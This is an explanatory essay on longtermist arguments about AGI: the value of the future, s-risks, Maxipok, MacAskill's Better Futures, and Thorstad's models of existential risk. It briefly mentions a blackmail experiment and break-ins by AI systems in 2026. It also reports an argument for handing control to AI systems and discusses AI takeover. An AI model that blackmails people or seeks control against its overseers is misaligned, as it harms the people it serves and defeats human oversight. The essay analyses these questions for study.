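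### May people favour their own descendants?

Many people would think it terrible for machines to replace humanity even if the machines were just as happy. Barnett calls this view human species preservationism and rejects it as speciesist. To show how demanding the view can be, he says someone who held it could accept delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years, even though billions of people would die early, if the delay made human extinction one percentage point less likely.

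The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference of this kind. He imagined benevolent and very wise aliens deciding that the universe would be better without us, and thought that people could still properly ask one another whose side they were on. Parents don't think they have to show that their children are better than other people's before putting them first. Similarly, people might want human languages, religions, sciences and families to continue because these are theirs.

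This kind of loyalty could be to human projects rather than to the human species. Someone who felt it could welcome digital descendants who continued those projects, and might feel some kinship with an AI trained on human literature. Loyalty also seems to support less than the astronomical argument does. Someone who wants humanity to survive has a strong reason to want people to keep the Earth, and perhaps many other planets, but loyalty does not seem to require that humans have all 20 billion reachable galaxies.

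### Should people hand over control deliberately?

Some people think humans should eventually give up most of their power. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions once those systems are aligned, well tested, far more intelligent than us and willing to change their values in response to good moral arguments. He proposes a gradual transfer, perhaps through giving digital minds political rights, not a takeover. Under a bargain, humans could keep governing the space around the Earth while AI used more distant galaxies to do as much good as possible.

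His reason is that he expects little from human rule. He guesses that a world run according to a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of an ideal one, and that a world with no moral plan would have less than 10% of that. He thinks human rule would probably lead to a world with no plan, which by his guesses would have less than 1% of the ideal world's value. On this view, 100 is a very low score in the table above, because the best future would be worth more than 10,000.

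These percentages are his guesses, based partly on how little effort people now put into finding out how to do the most good. He also claims that AI systems are already nicer than people. The blackmail experiment and the break-ins of 2026 make that claim hard to rely on, although his conditions would rule out handing power to any current system.

Handing over control would be hard to reverse, so people who keep it now could still hand it over later. Christiano uses this to argue for aligned AI even if some unaligned systems would be good successors, and a commenter makes the same point to Barnett. Barnett replies that keeping the option open is valuable only if people would use it well, and that it would be worth nothing if humans would never create a better AI civilisation even after learning that it was better. This is a fair limit on the argument, but it does not make an immediate handover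 any safer, because people currently have no good way to tell which successors would deserve control.

### Could the future be worse than nothing?

The lowest value in the table is zero, but a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. Researchers use the term "s-risk" for the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth.

An AI could cause suffering without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps animals avoid harm. A superintelligence that needed trillions of worker systems might build something like pain into them if that made them work better, and it might not care what they felt. How likely they are to suffer depends partly on how simple a mind can be and still feel pain. If only minds with a detailed sense of self can suffer, most worker systems might feel nothing.

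Human rulers could also cause suffering on this scale. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to hurt others out of sadism or revenge, since an AI with completely alien goals would have no reason to. People might also spread wild animals to other planets without considering whether the animals' lives would be worth living. If people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals, the victims could vastly outnumber all the humans who had ever lived.

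Small probabilities of such futures can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone thinks that an AI takeover has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 0, an 8% chance of one worth 50, and a 2% chance of one worth −300. The expected value is:

0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × (−300) = −2

A takeover would then be slightly worse than extinction, even though good outcomes were four times as likely as terrible ones. People disagree about whether −300 is reasonable. Some think the worst suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it, while others think extreme happiness could be as good as extreme suffering is bad.

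Preventing takeover may conflict with treating AI systems well. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, philosophers Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both misalignment and mistreatment. Developers might want to confine a system, read its thoughts, change its desires or delete it, and most people would strongly object to doing these things to a person. Leaving the system alone might be kinder but could put everyone else in danger. One way to avoid the conflict is not to build systems that might be conscious, if developers can tell which ones those are and their competitors also agree not to build them.

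### Is the future good in expectation?

Most estimates of how bad extinction would be assume that future lives will be good on average. The usual evidence is that people now live longer than their ancestors, lose far fewer children to disease and care about a wider circle of others. But this evidence covers only humans, and other beings matter too. Many researchers who study animal welfare think that most farmed animals, and probably most wild ones, experience more suffering than enjoyment, so total welfare could have been falling while human lives improved.

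In the unreviewed paper *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that the world has been improving, but doubts that this tells us much about the distant future. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political and economic forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead. Longtermists, by contrast, assume that lives will be good for millions or billions of years. Kruus also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can predict a future discovery in detail without already having made it.

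Kruus considers what would follow if we knew nothing about whether the distant future would be good. Every imaginable utopia would have an equally likely dystopia to cancel it out, so the expected value of the distant future would be zero. The value of preventing extinction would then come only from the lives of people alive now or soon to be born.

He applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe. On the most favourable estimate, with 10¹⁶ years of good life at stake, the proposal would save a year of life for about 12 cents. If only the present population counts, 4 × 10¹¹ years are at stake, 25,000 times fewer, and the cost rises to about $3,100. The best global health charities save a year of life for around $100. Kruus gives about $32 for this case, apparently because he used a 99% reduction in risk where the original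 calculation had 1%, and correcting the figure strengthens his argument.

Complete ignorance is a strong assumption, however, and a tiny departure from it changes the result. Kruus calculates how likely a good future has to be for the expected value to reach 10¹⁴ good lives, the lowest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. A probability of about 50.01% is enough if the future will contain 10¹⁸ lives, and about 50.00000001% is enough if it will contain 10²⁴. Someone who expects only 10¹⁴ lives would have to be certain that they would all be good.

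These thresholds are less reassuring than they look, because someone who put the probability of a good future at 49.99% would have to conclude, by the same arithmetic, that preventing extinction does astronomical harm. Nobody can judge the probability that finely, so someone close to 50% could not tell whether the future's expected value was enormously positive or enormously negative.

The best reason to think that the odds are clearly better than even is that people generally want good things. Many people try to make themselves and their families happy, and very few want suffering for its own sake. This is a reason to expect utopias more than dystopias without having to predict any particular event. A related argument is that human lives are rarely worse than never having been born, but Kruus points out that this may not apply to animals or digital minds. His point also limits the argument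 from good intentions. Factory farming happens without anyone wanting animals to suffer, so good intentions make good futures more likely only for beings whose welfare somebody cares about.

Lock-in would also weaken the argument from failed forecasts. Tetlock's experts were predicting a world in which thousands of causes could change the outcome. If AGI allowed some group to fix its values permanently, the distant future would depend much more on what that group wanted, and people could learn something about that in advance. It would then be easier to judge whether the future would be good or bad, though it might not be good.

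A person with no idea whether the future will be good overall can still have reasons to prevent an AI takeover. If the future has an expected value of zero, asteroid defence is worth little beyond the lives it saves now. But a takeover would still leave a future, so the person would need to judge only whether people or AI systems would make it better. Trying to stop anyone from creating vast numbers of suffering minds is an even safer choice, because it would improve the future whoever controlled it.

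## Is avoiding catastrophe enough for a good future?

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A magnificent civilisation and a mediocre one are both OK, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok on grounds that longtermists could accept. Forethought agrees that reducing existential risk is important, but thinks people can also do an enormous amount of good by improving the futures in which humanity survives.

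### Trading value for survival

Forethought describes a case in which Maxipok recommends the worse option. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But the world becomes less diverse and permanently more authoritarian, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected values are:

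Without a world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

With a world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

The world government raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, so Maxipok favours it, even though it lowers the expected value of the future by about 4%.

Forethought splits the impact of any action *x* into two parts:

Impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, counting catastrophe as zero. The subscript *b* marks a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they control. The first term is the action's existential impact, which is the only part included in maxipok, and the second is its trajectory impact. If the baseline is having no world government, forming one has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and a trajectory impact of 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5.

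The 5% loss is an assumption, and the result depends on how it compares with the risk. A world government that removed a 10% risk of extinction but caused the same loss would raise the expected value from 90 to 95. People who think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe can therefore reject Maxipok and still accept large permanent losses to prevent one.

### The two-cluster assumption

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Forethought calls a stricter version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one close to zero value and the other at a very high value, and nothing we do could move the future outside them. If differences within each cluster are also tiny compared with the gap between the clusters, Maxipok is close to correct,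 because nearly all the good anyone can do comes from moving probability from the low cluster to the high one.

Dichotomy seems false at first. A permanent world dictator might want to create the best possible society, the worst, or anything in between. The future after an AI takeover might not belong in the low cluster either, since by Christiano's guess it would be worth about 25% as much as a human one. Forethought considers three arguments that could still support Dichotomy.

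### Would surviving societies converge on the best one?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal path over time. A society good enough to achieve 1% of possible value might later achieve 90%. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough, while the rest escape.

Convergence would have to work even on a dictator who refused to reflect, or who learned what was good and didn't care. One argument that it might relies on how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is:

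U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. If f levels off as x grows, while g keeps rising in proportion to y, a sufficiently rich person will spend nearly all additional money on moral causes, even if they care only slightly about those causes. AGI could make people millions of times richer, so most of the universe's resources might go to moral causes.

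Forethought replies that selfish desires need not level off. Some people might want to live for as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each wanted to be the richest person alive, their combined demand would have no limit. People could also have mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) cites some evidence from today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about how people who own galaxies would behave, but it doesn't suggest that great wealth makes people mostly altruistic.

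People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so agreeing on them doesn't show that humanity is close to moral agreement. Once everyone had plenty of them, people would have to decide what to create for its own sake, and a life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy someone's preferences. Forethought compares people with different moral views to walkers who set off from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles.

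Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide to the future. Much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, people who will never exist cannot object to their absence, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

Forethought thinks moral convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which probably cause much of today's moral disagreement. This makes partial convergence plausible, but Dichotomy is true only if convergence is nearly certain among the societies that survive.

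### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Maxipok would also be roughly right if a very good future were easy to reach. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all are very happy and free. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

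One way to explain this reaction is that value has an upper limit. On such a view, the value of an outcome is:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Each *v* is one individual's wellbeing, and *f* always rises with the total but never passes a maximum. For example, if *f* turned a positive total *t* into 100*t* / (*t* + 1), 10 units of wellbeing would be worth about 91 and 1,000 units about 99.9. Most surviving civilisations would then be close to the maximum.

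The limit on value would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that the world hasn't nearly reached it already. If the limit applied to the whole universe, our decisions would also depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared. If the universe already contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity could change the total only slightly, and value would rise almost linearly over such a small change. Someone who held this view would therefore act much as if value had no limit.

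Bad futures create a further problem for Maxipok. Making a utopia ten times larger may not make it ten times better, but a hell ten times larger seems far worse. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, some futures could range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad instead of clustering together. Suppose a common-sense utopia in one star system comes close to the upper limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so using all of them to create suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of this would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and Maxipok would then be badly wrong.

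### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The third argument starts from the opposite idea, that a near-best future is extremely hard to reach. Suppose that one thing, which Forethought calls "valorium", produces more value from each unit of matter and energy than anything else. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. If ordinary good uses of resources produce less than a thousandth as much value as the best ones, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium is worth almost nothing by comparison.

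To judge whether avoiding catastrophe is enough, we need to know how the best uses of resources compare with the uses that future people are likely to choose. We can't infer this from the fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because people can aim for valuable ones. Most ways of arranging metal don't produce a working car, but General Motors makes cars reliably because it is trying to.

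Human experience gives mixed evidence. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. Both patterns could hold. For example, holding a newborn baby might be vastly better than eating ice cream, while holding twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby.

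Forethought also asks readers to compare a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with a gamble. The gamble offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral overall. Someone who prefers the guarantee doesn't seem to think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best human one.

Our judgement could be wrong, because there was little evolutionary pressure for humans to feel extreme joy. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing in seconds, but nothing can improve those chances as much as quickly. Other kinds of minds might therefore be capable of much greater happiness than we are. Forethought is agnostic about this claim, which seems right, since nobody has experience of such minds.

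### What if different groups share the future?

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. Suppose groups that want valorium control 30% of the reachable galaxies and everyone else creates almost nothing of value. The future would be worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% before settlement began would make the future permanently better without changing the chance of a catastrophe. Dichotomy would be false even though each galaxy would be either almost worthless or nearly perfect.

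Uncertainty about these questions also weakens Dichotomy. Someone who thinks it equally likely that possible futures fall into two clusters or that they could fall anywhere in between should expect a good chance of an intermediate outcome. The exception is if much more would be at stake in the two-cluster case. A theory on which the best things are extraordinarily good might determine our decisions even if it were unlikely. But then a theory on which they are a hundred times better might outweigh that one, and so on. Forethought takes this as a reason to distrust methods that give so much weight to extreme theories.

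A defender of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Forethought replies that if only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, altruists should maximise the probability that civilisation survives. They would then have little reason to work on AI alignment, because AI systems that took over would continue civilisation even if they killed every human. Forethought also considers lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. It recommends working on any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

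### How much is there to gain beyond survival?

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series called *Better Futures*, compares two ways of improving the long-run future. People can make survival more likely, or they can improve the future that follows if humanity survives, which he calls flourishing. "Survival" here means avoiding any event this century that would leave the future nearly worthless, so it excludes a takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), approximates the expected value of the future as:

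Expected value = S × F

S is the probability of survival, and F is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

With S at 80% and F at 10%, the future has an expected value of 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large as the shortfall in survival. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but he uses them as an illustration, not as measurements. In general, the ratio between the shortfalls is S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]. The first three rows below use his numbers, and the last two use more pessimistic views of survival and more optimistic views of what follows.

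| S | F | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

Flourishing has the larger shortfall whenever S is greater than F. Someone who thinks humanity will probably lose control of AI, but would do well if it kept control, should disagree with MacAskill and conclude that survival has the larger shortfall.

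Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, so smaller changes matter more in practice. In a footnote to the full series, *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates that, on his numbers, raising F (the value of the future if we survive) by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising S (the chance of survival) by one point. Work on survival would still be better if the same effort could raise S by more than 8 times as many points as F.

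MacAskill adds Philip Trammell's point that the worlds most at risk may also have worse futures if they survive. Suppose half of possible worlds are well run, with a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 15% if they survive. The other half are badly run, with a 60% chance of survival and a future worth 5%. If someone removed all the risk, nearly all the worlds they rescued would be badly run. The rescued worlds would be worth about 5% on average, compared with 11% for the worlds that would have survived anyway. This makes work on survival less valuable than the simple model suggests.

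### Why a wonderful future could fall far short

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes the case for a low F. It calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, and argues that few futures are mostly great unless people deliberately aim for what is best. It points out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave moral failings, such as slavery, often without recognising them. Today, environmentalists, religious conservatives, socialists and opponents of factory farming all think the world has gone badly wrong, though for different reasons.

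Even a common-sense utopia could have serious flaws that its inhabitants didn't notice. On the total view, a civilisation confined to one solar system would miss nearly all the value available in billions of galaxies. If people filled those galaxies with blissful minds that had no knowledge, friendship or independence, the result might lack almost everything that makes life worth living. But if pleasure is all that matters, a galaxy of scholars and artists might be a tremendous waste. There may be no safe option that is excellent on nearly all reasonable moral views.

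Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.03, while the top 0.1% of futures are worth about 0.48 or more. A society could do well on four factors and still lose most of the value by doing badly on the fifth.

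The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If they were, only about one future in 1,330 would score above 0.5. If each society instead scored the same on all five, depending on how wise it was, about 13% of futures would. The result also depends on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that with hundreds of factors the average future could be worth so little that flourishing became astronomically more important than survival. Since nobody knows how many factors there are, the model can explain why F might be low, but we can't use it to calculate F.

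Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral theories make a mostly great future hard to reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, people would have to use most of the reachable universe in nearly the best way. If the value of good things has an upper limit and bad things count separately, a civilisation spread across the universe could fall short of a mostly great future because of a single star system's worth of suffering. The main exceptions are theories that first subtract bad from good, then apply a low upper limit to the difference humanity makes. On such a theory, a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equally intense happiness and one more utopian star system would count as mostly great, which seems absurd.

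Theories of value can recommend opposite policies depending on whether they limit how good or bad a future can be. Suppose a cautious policy has a 90% chance of leading to a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. If value has no limit, a common-sense utopia might be worth only 0.0001 of the best future, and the worst future might be as bad as the best is good. The ambitious policy would then have an expected value of about 0.6, compared with 0.05 for the cautious one. If value has limits in both directions and a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the cautious policy has the higher expected value, at 0.77 compared with 0.6.

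The low estimates of F also imply something that many people will reject. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles, so if the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, it is no better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would probably refuse that gamble if life were likely to go well without it. Part of their reluctance may come from concern for people alive now, which the comparison deliberately leaves out. The rest is evidence that F is higher than 10%, unless, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, our intuitions are unreliable at this scale.

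### Could people trade their way to a great future?

People who disagree about what is best could still bargain. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small minority were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers trade the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. MacAskill once thought that the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential even if humanity survived, but he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, partly because of arguments like this one.

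Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have less to offer each other, unless they find a use of resources that satisfies both. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal were very specific, a compromise might achieve little more for either group than using its own share separately.

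Threats could make trade worse than having no contact. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good elsewhere. Trade would also fail if the few people in power all had mistaken values, or if a majority banned something that only a minority recognised as valuable.

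Someone who doubted that others would ever share their values might try to gain as much power as possible. Forethought gives an example of why this would achieve little. A person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of its value under their complete control. In a world where many people would come to agree, the same person could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, if F were 10%. That seems more achievable for most people, though perhaps not for someone who already runs a country or a leading AI company.

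### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, it would be dangerous to choose one now and try to build it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) instead proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which society could find its way to a near-best future, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still get a good education.

A viatopia would probably have material abundance, advanced science, very low risk of catastrophe and reliable ways to avoid war. People would be able to reflect on their values, better arguments would tend to win, and many different futures would remain possible. One version is the "long reflection", an idea from MacAskill and Ord, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes time to work out what kind of society would be best.

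Forethought contrasts viatopia with solving urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". Popper's approach avoids the dangers of utopian planning, but it gives little help if AGI creates many enormous problems at once and people have to decide which come first. Viatopia has a similar difficulty when its goals conflict, because a list of desirable conditions doesn't determine how much of one to give up for another. The world government in Forethought's example would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it would also reduce moral diversity.

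### What this means for AGI

Someone who follows Maxipok might be satisfied with AI systems that never seek power and always accept correction. MacAskill also wants advanced AI to have good values and be willing to reflect on them. People may rely on these systems for advice about what to do with the future, and an adviser that only helped its owner pursue existing goals could help its owner act on bad values more effectively. MacAskill has since worked partly on AI character. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists two 2026 essays on the subject that he wrote with Davidson, one of which argues in its title that AI "should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial".

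The distribution of power matters even if nobody plans a coup. A small group might govern kindly enough to avoid an existential catastrophe but leave out moral views that would have made the future much better. Forethought therefore wants no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern AGI. That goal could conflict with safety, because a careless AGI developer might be harder to stop if there are many developers.

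People could give digital minds too few rights or too many. If people treated them as property, digital minds might live much worse lives than they could have had. With full voting rights, they could quickly outnumber human voters and control most political decisions, which would be a grave loss on views that give special importance to human values. The first rules on space could also determine who controls nearly all the resources that will ever be available. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them.

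It is much less clear that such work would succeed. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his view, so he claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival have roughly similar priority. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* presents its proposals as a proof of concept and says that further research is often the most important next step. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that we may not be able to predict even whether a policy will help or harm. For example, a space treaty signed now could prevent a better one from being written later with the help of superintelligent advisers, and promoting democracy could do harm if it led to immediate space settlement. Giving treaties expiry dates would reduce the first risk, though governments might renew a bad treaty.

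A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* complains that Forethought seems to have a very specific picture of life after AGI, including an intelligence explosion and perhaps an early race for resources in space. Rules for dividing galaxies would be of little use if space settlement were centuries away. Other proposals depend less on that picture. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* notes that the approach brings longtermists closer to ordinary ethics by giving them reasons to promote peace, democracy and good government. People have long worked on these causes, so progress on them may be easier than on the rights of digital minds. But many people already work on them for other reasons, which weakens MacAskill's claim that the world neglects flourishing.

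## Would AGI end the period of high risk?

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century does much less good if another one is likely in the next. People who think the risk is high therefore have to explain why humanity would survive long enough to have a vast future. Many longtermists answer that the danger is temporary, and that AGI would end it if the transition went well. David Thorstad has worked out how much the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on this answer.

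### The value of the future under constant risk

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving this century, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

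V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it secures this century's value, *v*, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is:

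fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction gains the same amount whether the risk starts high or low. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but the future is then worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add no more than the value of one extra century.

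This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The problem is greater when we compare equal numbers of percentage points. One point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05*v*, while one point off a 2% risk is worth ten times as much. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that risk persists and estimates that humanity will last only another 8,200 years, with about a trillion more people.

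Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If each century's value grows in proportion to its distance from the present, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the cut gains 4.5*v*. Cubic growth, which a civilisation might achieve by spreading through space in every direction at a steady speed, raises the gain to 60.5*v*. That figure is small because the risk is high. With a risk of 0.2% per century, the same cubic growth would make a 10% cut worth about 75 million *v*. He also considers an action that cuts the risk by 10% in every future century, which would still gain only about 0.56*v* at a starting risk of 20%.

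### Adding a time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations enter a dangerous period when they acquire powerful technology, and that the ones that learn to limit its use survive. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, with existential risk that is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

In Thorstad's version, the perils last *N* centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops to a lower constant level, *s*. A civilisation that gets through has a future worth V_safe = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* now gains:

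Gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

The first term is the extra value realised during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *v*. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century (*fr*) multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

Suppose the risk is 20% during the perils and 0.01% afterwards. V_safe is then 0.9999*v* / 0.0001, or 9,999*v*. If the perils last two centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains:

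0.1 × (1 − 0.8²)v + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v ≈ 0.04v + 159.98v ≈ 160v

If they last twenty centuries, the chance of surviving the other nineteen is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, and the gain is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰)v + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ × 9,999v ≈ 0.10v + 2.88v ≈ 3v

The first three rows below are Thorstad's, and the last applies the same formula to a still lower risk.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
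|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 2,684v | 288v | 0.5v |

(At one point his text pairs 160*v* with a later risk of 0.1%, but his own table and the formula give 16*v* there.)

The length of the high-risk period matters so much for the same reason it would to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense for them to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

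A short time of perils also reverses Thorstad's most surprising conclusion, that higher risk makes reducing it less valuable. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 160*v* at a current risk of 20%, but only about 20*v* at 2%. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the version of the paper that Thorstad posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated that the value of a proportional cut rises with the current risk as long as the perils last less than 1/*r* centuries, which is five centuries at a risk of 20%.

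So a pessimist can consistently think that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable, but only by expecting the risk to fall soon and by a very large amount. Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 working paper with the same title, but in the 2023 paper he concluded only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

### Why the danger from AGI might pass

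In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a planet with no way to deflect asteroids is more likely to suffer a large impact in a million years than in a thousand. A transition risk, which he called a step risk, comes from moving between conditions and ends when the move is complete. A state risk of 0.1% per century leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. A single transition with a 20% risk leaves an 80% chance of surviving either period, if there are no other dangers.

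According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, likewise treats superintelligence as a one-time risk. It argues that superintelligence won't kill us if it is impossible, and that if we survive its arrival, the greatest danger may have passed. One of Thorstad's commenters adds that any later AI that wanted to destroy humanity would face an earlier one that was at least as capable and had a head start.

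This works best if the first superintelligence is well aligned and stays ahead of its rivals. If many companies kept releasing new systems, each release could add its own risk, and the danger from AI would then behave like a state risk. A hundred releases with a 0.2% risk each would carry a total risk of 18%, nearly as much as a single transition with a 20% risk, and there might be more than a hundred releases.

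AGI would also have to reduce the other dangers. In reply to the persistent-risk view, Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that advanced technology could do this. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and local production would let economies recover from a war or other disruption. AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. In Bostrom's version, a single authority guided by superintelligence is powerful enough to manage every existential risk. If all this happened within the present century, the perils would last one century, and the 10% cut in Thorstad's example would gain 200*v*.

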